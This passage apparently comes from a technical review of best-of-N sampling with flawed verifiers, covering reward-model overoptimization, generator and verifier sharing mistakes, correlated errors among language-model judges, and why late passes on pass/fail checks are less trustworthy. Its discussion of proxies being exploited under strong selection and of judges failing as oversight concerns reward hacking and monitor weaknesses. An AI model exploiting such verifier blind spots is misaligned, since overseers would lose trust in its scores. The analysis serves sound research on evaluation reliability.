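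These curves are all averages over many prompts. The paper also tracks the winning answer to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the winner is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it is an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scores much higher but which has a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it is an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold reward on this question therefore falls and then rises instead of following the parabola. The gold model rates the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer to the riddle, but its scores still count as true quality in this experiment.

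### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, a term from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. A proxy learns a relationship that holds for the answers in its training data, but strong selection picks answers outside that range, where the relationship fails. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

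They interpret the two constants in the formula as reflecting two kinds of error. The proxy's own score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the amount by which α falls short of that growth rate to regressional Goodhart, the selection of lucky errors. They attribute the β term, which produces the decline, to extremal Goodhart.

The argument for this is mostly by elimination, since regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't produce a decline. But a decline can also come from normal errors whose spread is wider for worse answers, even when no answer leaves the training range. Kwa and colleagues mention two possibilities, that error depends on quality and that the open models they examined lack heavy-tailed errors that were present in OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used. A smaller β in larger proxies doesn't show which explanation is right, because a larger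 model could have less of any of these kinds of error.

With best-of-n, the winner of 1,000 draws is a rare output of the same generator that produced the training comparisons, so it is "outside the training range" only in a loose sense. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompt and about three in the top 1 in 60,000. The training data therefore included a few answers as extreme as the ones the proxy selects, spread thinly over many prompts. I find extremal Goodhart plausible in this weaker sense, that the proxy had too few examples at the top to learn from. The experiment doesn't test this directly. One test would be to add training comparisons from the top of the proxy's ranking and see whether β shrinks more than it does with the same number of ordinary comparisons.

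### Noisy labels and more labels

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with public models. Their generator was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they treated scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as true quality. The proxies were Pythia models with only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons with either clean labels or 25% of the labels flipped. They trained four proxies for each setting. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million responses in all.

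When true reward rose and then fell as more samples were drawn, tuning the number of samples recovered the peak reward. They note that if the proxy conflicts with true reward from the start, the best policy is not to use it to select samples.

Flipped training labels work differently from Hou's flipped verdicts. A reward model learns from many labels at once, and with 25% flips the better response still wins three comparisons out of four, so the model could recover the right order with unlimited data. With limited data, the flips halve the average signal, and the model needs about four times as many comparisons to learn a feature weakly related to quality as well as it would without flips. The trained model repeats any resulting mistake every time it scores the same kind of answer, so the mistake can keep such answers at the top of the ranking, which a fresh random flip for each verdict can't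 do.

Noisy labels aren't necessary for the decline, although the featured examples in the main text of Khalaf and colleagues come from proxies trained on them. Gao and colleagues used labels without noise, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and gold reward still fell.

More labels raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192. The paper's theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of log M, and a fit of that form explains 99.2% of the variance. A fit with log M explains 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. They rule out faster growth, since √M explains only 80.3% and M only 57.1%. Over this 500-fold increase in labels, the square root of log M grows by just 40%.

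These peaks come from a limited grid of N values, so if gold reward was still rising at 8,192 samples for the best-trained proxies, their true peaks are higher. Finding the peak also required the gold scores. A developer without them would have to guess N and could get a gold reward well below the peak.

### From a sufficient cause to an actual one

Heavy-tailed independent errors, a reversed top slice and an undertrained reward model all make true quality rise and then fall as more samples are drawn. Each experiment shows that its mechanism is enough to cause a decline, but not that the mechanism operates in a particular real verifier. The shape of that verifier's curve can't identify the mechanism either, unless the curve extends far enough to show where it ends. With enough samples, quality returns to the generator's average under heavy-tailed errors (if quality itself has a light enough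 tail), but falls only to the 95th percentile when the top 5% is reversed. Few experiments draw enough samples to see this difference.

Hou similarly cautions that the flipped verdicts don't show how a learned reward model with correlated errors would behave. The gold-model experiments are closer to real use because the proxy develops its own mistakes. But Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, and that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same bad answer, the experiment records it as a success.

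## Verifier mistakes shared with the generator

A verifier that overrates a wrong answer overrates it every time the generator writes it, so drawing more samples doesn't correct the error. The error lowers accuracy sooner when the generator writes that answer more often. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the verifier will overrate wrong answers that the generator writes often, and one of them will turn up within a few draws.

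Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time. One wrong answer has a probability of 10%, and 500 others have a probability of 0.1% each. The verifier ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones with a single exception. If the exception is the common mistake, best-of-N is right when that mistake doesn't appear and the right answer does, so

accuracy with N samples = 0.9^N − 0.5^N

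If the exception is one of the 500 rare mistakes, accuracy is 0.999^N − 0.599^N.

| Samples | Verifier overrates the common mistake | Verifier overrates a rare mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 78% |
| 10 | 35% | 98% |
| 12 | 28% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 90% |

In both columns the verifier is wrong about one answer out of 501. Accuracy peaks at 60% with three samples in the first column and at 99% with twelve in the second. If the verifier misjudged a wrong answer picked at random, the result would nearly always match the second column, so the early peak comes from the overlap between the verifier's mistakes and the generator's.

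Choosing the most common answer would work well on this question, because the right answer is four times as common as any wrong one. Best-of-N selects by score alone, so it submits the overrated answer even if that answer appears only once.

The accuracy curve alone can't show that the verifier makes the same error every time it scores a given answer. If it instead overrated wrong samples at random, one time in six, each sample would still have a 10% chance of being wrong and overrated, and the first column would be the same. Averaging several scores for each answer would remove random errors, but no number of scores from the same verifier would remove an error it makes every time.

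### Asking more judges

Asking several verifiers helps less when they accept the same wrong answers, and Iyengar found that language-model judges often do. The test used public data in which eight judges had accepted or rejected answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepts 51% of the wrong answers. If the verdicts were independent, at most 15% of the wrong answers would be accepted by six or more judges.

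Majority voting among judges amplifies whatever verdict most of them give. If six of eight judges accept an answer, one call to a randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, and the majority of nine such calls accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, the majority vote lowers the chance from 25% to 5%. Extra calls therefore make a wrong answer less likely to be accepted if it fools a minority of the judges, but more likely if it fools most of them.

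They also change how often right answers get through. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a right answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With p again the chance that a single sample is right, accepted answers have

odds of being right = p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k

So k calls give lower precision than one call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

which means that voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

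Iyengar illustrates the condition with a generator that is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% are each accepted by three quarters of verifier calls and the rest by one call in twenty, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers, voting accepts no more of them, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each right answer is instead accepted by 60% of calls, voting raises the acceptance of right answers to 100%, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though voting also accepts more wrong answers.

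On MATH-500, going from one call to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by a factor of 1.052 and of right answers by a factor of 1.026. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, but average precision hardly changed. The accuracy of the submitted answers changed by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 25% and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of the questions, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Shared mistakes evidently limit the value of extra judges much more on one benchmark than on the other.

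Even on GPQA, the judges' rates of accepting right and wrong answers both varied considerably with the difficulty of the question. A forecast based on the same average rates for every question gave gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the real ones. Extra judge calls also use compute that could go to more samples. When one call used as much compute as one sample, always making nine calls on GPQA was on average 3.8 points less accurate than the best allocation of the same compute, and always making one call was 2.6 points less accurate.

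These experiments measured real selection among repeated samples, but the system picked at random from the accepted answers. Under that rule, shared mistakes lower the level at which accuracy plateaus, but they can't make it fall as N grows. Accuracy could fall if the system instead ranked answers by how many of the eight judges accept them. At large N, it would choose among answers that all eight accept, and accuracy would eventually fall if those answers were right less often than answers with seven votes. A third of wrong answers get at least six votes, but right answers get more than seven on average, so these figures don't establish whether accuracy would fall.

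### Experiments on selection with a shared mistake

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared mistake damages selection by adding a misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming problems. The sentence might claim, for example, that an input list is never empty. They did not change the hidden tests, which decide whether a program is right. A generator then wrote 64 programs for each problem, and a verifier that saw the same misleading sentence wrote tests to choose among them.

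The false premise lowered the accuracy of the selected program in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Some of this loss comes from the generator, whose first-sample accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points. In two of the combinations, both on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, the premise did not reduce coverage. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, both with and without the false premise, 78.7% of problems had at least one correct program among the 64, but the accuracy of the selected program fell from 74.7% to 68.7% when the premise was added.

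However, correct programs were also rarer in the pool, which makes selection harder for any imperfect verifier. He and colleagues therefore kept the programs written under the false premise and deleted that premise only from the verifier's instructions. With each of the three verifiers they tried, the system then chose a wrong program less often when a correct one was available. Since the programs were the same, this improvement must come from the verifier.

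The mistake spreads when the tests leave out the inputs that would expose it. A program that fails only on empty lists passes every test that doesn't include one. Under the false premise, the share of tests with an input that contradicted the premise fell by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12.9 for the 14-billion one and 18.9 for the 32-billion one. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect.

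Generating more tests or programs recovered little of the lost accuracy when the same verifier made the final choice. Evidence from outside the generator and verifier, such as results from a checker that had not seen the premise, helped more, and He et al. report a gain of 5.4 percentage points.

The experiment is strong evidence that a shared mistake makes selection worse, but it doesn't show accuracy declining as N grows. Even with the false premise, the program selected from 64 samples was right more often than the first sample in all eleven combinations. He and colleagues tested only 1 and 64 samples, so accuracy could have peaked in between and then fallen. Because they planted the false premise, the experiment also doesn't show how often generators and verifiers share mistakes without one.

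In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring mistakes rather than planted ones. They used 37 models on nine benchmarks and had each verifier judge its own answers, answers from other models in its family and answers from models in other families. They defined a verifier's gain as its precision minus the generator's accuracy, which predicts how much a system would improve by drawing samples until the verifier accepted one. They also ran this procedure for 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question. The measured improvements followed the predicted ones, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

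Verification helped most when the verifier and generator came from different families, and least when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also used numerical representations of text to measure how similar two models' written solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. For pairs from different families, the gain from verification shrank as similarity rose.

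Shared mistakes are a plausible explanation, but this comparison can't isolate them. When a strong model checks its own answers, there is less room for improvement, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard questions, where any verifier would struggle. Weaker models from other families leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes are likely to be easier to catch. The similarity score doesn't measure shared mistakes either, because two models may write similar solutions when both are right.

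Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains from self-checking are also small because some models already check their work while writing, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

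Only Iyengar, He et al., and Lu et al. measured how shared mistakes affect selection from repeated samples. Iyengar also tracked the accuracy of the top-scored sample as N grew, but did not link it to shared mistakes. The studies that follow measured only agreement, which shows how common shared mistakes are, and did not run best-of-N.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% expected if a model picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even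 after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models could exceed this baseline even if their training had nothing in common. For best-of-N, a wrong answer that the generator tends to produce and the verifier tends to score highly is equally harmful whatever caused the shared mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A short calculation shows what it would do in best-of-N. On a question that the judge gets right, accuracy equals coverage. On a question that it gets wrong, it accepts only its own wrong answer. Suppose the generator writes that answer with probability e. If it doesn't appear, all the candidates tie and the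 system picks one at random, so

accuracy with N samples = p × (1 − e)^(N−1)

Accuracy falls from the first extra sample. With p at 40%, accuracy at ten samples is about 15% if e is 10%, but still about 40% if e is 0.1%. The judge's error rate determines how many questions are at risk, and the overlap between its errors and the generator's determines how soon accuracy on those questions falls. Agreement between two models' single answers gives only a rough estimate of e, because e depends on the full distribution of the generator's answers to a question.

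Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for chance in a different way. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. An older measure, *error consistency*, allows for this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts agreement on the option itself:

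CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

CAPA calculates chance agreement as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

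CAPA reflects shared successes as well as shared mistakes. If the same two models were wrong on exactly the same questions but never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would still be 0.375. However, if each model graded the other's answers by comparing them with its own answers, neither would accept the other's wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Adjusting for the graded models' accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring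 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

For judges that choose the better of two responses, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated the correlation between one judge's errors and another's, which is zero for independent judges. Their main panel consisted of five open models with two styles of prompt each, and its average correlation was 0.21. The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

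n/(1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. This number describes how precisely the panel's average vote estimates an error rate. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Newer and more accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models didn't help much. The correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, though only 0.07 between leading and open models. Less correlated errors don't guarantee a more accurate panel, however. A mixed panel of eleven judges was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

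Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined a single verifier's errors across eight samples for the same question. In nearly 25,000 groups of mathematical answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rule-based checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so by the same formula eight samples amount to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote units, and 0.59 for symbolic expressions. Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question.

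This kind of correlation concentrates errors on some questions. Accuracy on those questions can collapse at small N, while accuracy on the others holds up at much larger N. The exact formula for best-of-N still applies, because it only requires samples for the same question to be independent of each other.

Some measures of agreement don't adjust for chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Errors measured against the same outcomes will correlate to some extent. Two forecasters who put every event at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception.

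In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different type of model built to make decisions.

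*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found less overlap between judges' errors. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether work met a list of requirements, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some overlap is expected by chance. If two judges each erred independently on 20% of items, both would be wrong on 11% of the items that either got wrong. Still, these judges seem to share far fewer mistakes than the three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, so how much judges share mistakes probably depends a good deal on the task.

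### Judges and their own model family

Many developers avoid using a model to judge answers from its own family, and recent measurements give mixed support to this rule. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges each rated models of their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges' ratings would suggest. The effect was too small to decide the rankings, since GPT-5.4 came first with every judge and the Qwen judge put its own family last.

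Two other studies found no preference among judges for models of their own family. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave credit for 62% of the required points in answers from GPT-6 Luna, a model of the same family, while a Qwen judge gave credit for 82%. The GPT judge was stricter than the Qwen judge with every model, and the gap was widest for GPT-6 Luna. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), none of the judges tested for an AI dental hygiene coach met the study's criterion for favouring its own family.

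If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer from its own model family, the bonus doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks from a single generator, because all N candidates get it. The bonus matters when candidates come from several generators, or when the system accepts every answer above a fixed score. With one generator, a judge from the same family makes the top-scored answer less accurate only if it overrates particular wrong answers relative to right ones, which can't be determined from each model's average rating.

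## Pass/fail checks and hard questions

When a system ranks answers by score, its accuracy on a question can fall as more samples are drawn. If it instead uses a check that only accepts or rejects answers, such as a set of unit tests, accuracy can only rise towards a ceiling, as it did with the randomly flipped verdicts.

Suppose a system draws answers to one question until one passes, up to N attempts, and submits nothing if all of them fail. Each sample is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, so a sample passes with probability

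s = pT + (1 − p)F

The system reaches attempt k only if the first k − 1 samples all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). That attempt then produces an accepted right answer with probability pT. Adding up the N attempts gives

accuracy with N attempts = (pT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the verifier's precision, and the second is the chance that anything passes. Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N samples and picks at random among those that pass. The two procedures are equivalent because picking at random is the same as shuffling the samples and taking the first one that passes, and shuffling independent samples doesn't change their distribution.

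With p = 30%, T = 90% and F = 10%, the precision is 79%. Accuracy rises with every extra attempt, from 27% with one to 69% with five and 78% with ten, but it never exceeds 79%. The chance of submitting a wrong answer rises in the same proportion, from 7% with one attempt towards 21%.

If a question's p is already known, an answer that passes at attempt 2,000 is as likely to be correct as one that passes at attempt 2. Each attempt is an independent draw with the same p, T and F, so the earlier failures give no further information about the next answer.

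The 27% for one attempt is below the 30% that the system would get without any verifier, because the check rejects some right answers and the system can't try again. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified. Accepting a single patch only if a language-model verifier scored it above 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

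Since a second passing answer is no better than the first, a system can stop at the first one and save the remaining attempts. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

### Why late passes deserve less trust

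The value of p for a given question is not known in advance, but a run of failed checks is evidence that the question is hard. For example, suppose easy and hard questions are equally common, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If samples are right 50% of the time on easy questions, 55% of them pass, and 91% of those passes are right. If samples are right 1% of the time on hard questions, 10.9% of them pass, and only 9% of those passes are right.

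By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that a question is easy by the probability of that result on an easy question divided by its probability on a hard one. The probability of failure is 45% on an easy question and 89.1% on a hard one, so each failure roughly halves the odds. Each pass multiplies them by 55/10.9, or about 5.

| Attempt that first passes | Chance that the question is easy | Chance that the answer is right |
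|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 77% |
| 2 | 72% | 68% |
| 3 | 56% | 55% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

The verifier is no worse on the tenth attempt than on the first, but by then nearly all the easy questions have passed, so the late passes come from hard questions. Wrong answers to these are so common that accepting just 10% of them still lets through far more wrong answers than there are right ones.

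Average accuracy still rises with every attempt, since it rises on both kinds of question. It is 25.5% with one attempt, 46.6% with five and 49.6% with twenty. But wrong submissions also rise, from 7.5% to 24.4% and then 45.4%. Going from five attempts to twenty raises accuracy by three percentage points and wrong submissions by 21.

### Unit tests checked against fuller tests

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured these effects on two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which served as the verifier. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests, and they counted a program as right if it passed all of them. They used at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

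One incorrect program that passed the original tests was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. The tests contained only whole numbers, so the rounding had no effect. Others failed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

When weaker models wrote the programs, a larger share of those that passed the original tests were wrong. The relationship was close to linear across model families, and stronger on the problems with poor tests (70 of 150 on HumanEval and 128 of 321 on MBPP). The share of passing programs that are correct is the ceiling in the pass/fail formula. If a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's single-sample accuracy, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it draws. Several of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

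A weak model's exact ceiling is uncertain because on some problems none of its programs passed. Command Light, for example, had many such problems even after 1,000 samples each. Stroebl and colleagues give a lower bound that counts precision on these problems as 0% and an upper bound that counts it as 100%. The hard-question effect suggests that the true value is closer to the lower bound, since problems with no pass in 1,000 attempts are presumably among the hardest.

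Stroebl and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier and tests written by people. They did not study tests written by a language model, which might let through more wrong programs and also reject right ones. Their verifier accepted every right answer because they removed the problems on which a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones.

### When a wrong submission has a cost

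A program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each right submission a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty c for each wrong one, and counted no submission as zero. For a single question,

reward with N attempts = (precision − c × (1 − precision)) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor doesn't depend on N. If it is positive, every extra attempt helps, and if it is negative, the best number of attempts is zero. So a single question with a known p can't have a finite best number above zero. Such a number comes from using the same limit for easy and hard questions.

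Over a set of questions, attempt k is worth making if an answer that first passes on that attempt is right with probability above c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. For the two kinds of question in the table, a penalty of 1 requires more than 50%, so the system should stop after three attempts. A penalty of 2 requires more than 67%, so it should stop after two. A penalty of 4 requires more than 80%, which even a first-attempt pass doesn't reach, so the system should make no attempts. If the penalty is below about 0.1, another attempt is always worthwhile, because even on the hard questions 9% of passes are right.

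In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues took the first program to pass within K attempts, for K up to 200, and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the same samples. At a penalty of 4, the best K was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. They report that the best K is often below ten and attribute this to how difficulty is distributed. A model nearly always solves one cluster of problems and hardly ever solves another.

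They could not explain one exception. The share of passes that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best K was much higher, especially at low penalties. More problems may be moderately difficult for these models, in which case failures would separate easy problems from hard ones more slowly.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a model with two levels of difficulty, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with samples right 87% of the time, and 42% are hard, with samples right 13% of the time. The tests accept all right programs and 25% of wrong ones. The chance that a first pass is right is then 84% at attempt one, 58% at two, 42% at three and 38% at four, and it levels off at 37%. The best number of attempts is three for a penalty of 0.7, two for a penalty of 1 and one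 for a penalty of 2. (The printed formula for the reward counts earlier rejections twice, which distorts the size of each attempt's reward but not its sign, so the best number stays the same.)

The conclusion stops applying when the penalty for a wrong submission is small enough. On a hard task, a sample is an accepted right answer 13% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 21.75% of the time. If the penalty for a wrong submission is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a right one, attempts on hard tasks have a positive expected reward, and the only reason to stop is the cost of computing. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate the penalty in practice, but for security-sensitive code they expect it to be well above the reward.

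Stroebl and colleagues found a decrease in the reward after subtracting penalties, not in accuracy. When the penalty is zero, the reward equals the accuracy, and with pass/fail checks accuracy can only rise or level off as more samples are drawn. Later writers sometimes misdescribe the result as a fall in accuracy. For example, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that flawed verifiers decreased "true accuracy" in Stroebl and colleagues' work.

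### People recheck accepted mathematics answers

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how the trustworthiness of an accepted answer changes with the number of attempts needed to get it. They study how to collect training examples, each of which needs an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem. Qwen3-8B answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program accepted an answer if its final result matched the reference.

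The researchers sorted problems into three groups. In group one, exactly one of the first two answers passed. In group two, the first two failed but at least one of the next two passed. In group three, the first four failed but at least one of the next four passed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics rechecked 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models rechecked 1,000 per group.

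| Share of accepted answers judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The increase from 28% to 49% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the increase from 28% to 35% could be. One model found about half as many errors as the mathematicians did and the other about a quarter, but the share of answers each model found to be wrong also roughly doubled from the first group to the last. This is good evidence for the hard-question effect, since the same checking program accepted all the answers.

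Most of the answers that failed the recheck probably had the right final result but faulty reasoning, because the program already had the right result. The two model judges had instructions to reject lucky guesses and unjustified steps. Faulty reasoning matters for training data, but a user who wants only the final number would count many of these answers as right. The table therefore can't show how often late passes give a wrong result.

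Rao and colleagues explain the increase with a formula. If the verifier accepts every right answer,

share of passes that are wrong = (1 − p)F/(p + (1 − p)F)

This is one minus the precision. It doesn't contain N, but it is larger when p is smaller, and a problem whose first passing answer comes late probably has a small p. When one answer in N has passed, Rao and colleagues estimate the chance of passing as 1/N and solve for p. Substituting that p into the formula gives (N − 1)F/(1 − F), capped at 100%. With F = 10%, the result is 11% for N = 2 and 78% for N = 8, a much steeper rise than the mathematicians found.

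Their second version treats all values of p as equally likely before any attempt and then updates on the outcomes. They prove that the expected share of wrong passes still increases with N. Working out their integrals gives a simple expression:

expected share of passes that are wrong = NF/(1 + NF)

If we pick an accepted answer at random from the attempts that define each group, it comes with one, two or four known failures, so N = 2, 3 and 5. With F set to 19.4% to match the first group, the formula gives 28%, 37% and 49%, very close to the measured 28%, 35% and 49%. Some of that agreement must be luck, because each measurement has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. Still, one fixed error rate and a spread of difficulties are enough to produce an increase this large.

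Rao and colleagues conclude that at very large N nearly all the newly accepted answers are wrong. This depends on having enough problems that the generator almost never solves. In the example with two kinds of question, the share of newly accepted answers that are wrong levels off at 91%. If the generator solved every problem at least a tenth of the time and F were 10%, that share could not exceed 47%.

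Wang and colleagues also checked by hand for flawed reasoning behind correct final answers, mostly in solutions that a reward model had selected. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct and 256 samples per problem, the flawed share was higher on harder problem sets, so a pass was less trustworthy there. As the number of samples grew, accuracy generally rose whether they counted all correct final answers or only those with sound reasoning, but a gap between the two measures remained.

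The gap was wider when a problem counted as solved if any sample reached the right result. A single lucky guess on a hard problem then earns full credit, so coverage measured by final results alone is likely to overstate how many problems a generator can really solve.

### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Wang et al. and Rao et al. use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of passing answers that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. This is different from F, the share of wrong answers that pass.

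Stroebl and colleagues write that a model's false-positive rate correlates strongly with its single-sample accuracy. Their abstract doesn't give the direction, but the rate falls as models improve. Their plots show precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, so their false-positive rate is one minus precision.

Iyengar computed F from the same released programs and found that it rises as models improve. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and F was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but they measured a different quantity, and theirs falls as models improve.

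Both findings can be true. Suppose two generators, one with 10% accuracy and the other with 85%, write 2,000 programs each. These accuracies are invented for illustration, but the two values of F are Iyengar's. Suppose also that the tests accept every correct program.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all accepted | 200 | 1,700 |
| Wrong programs | 1,800 | 300 |
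| Wrong programs accepted | 27 | 93 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 5.2% |

The stronger generator's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often as the weaker one's, but its passing programs are more likely to be right because it writes far fewer wrong programs and far more right ones. In general, the share of passing answers that are wrong falls if the odds that a sample is right, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than F/T does. Here the odds grow about 51-fold.

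A likely reason for the rise in F is that weak models often write programs that don't work at all, and almost any test catches those. A strong model's wrong programs more often fail on unusual inputs, which a short list of tests may not include. F therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator, and a value measured on an old model's answers can be far too low for a new model.

For reward models, much of the effect may come from where developers set the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. When he adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, that count fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give.

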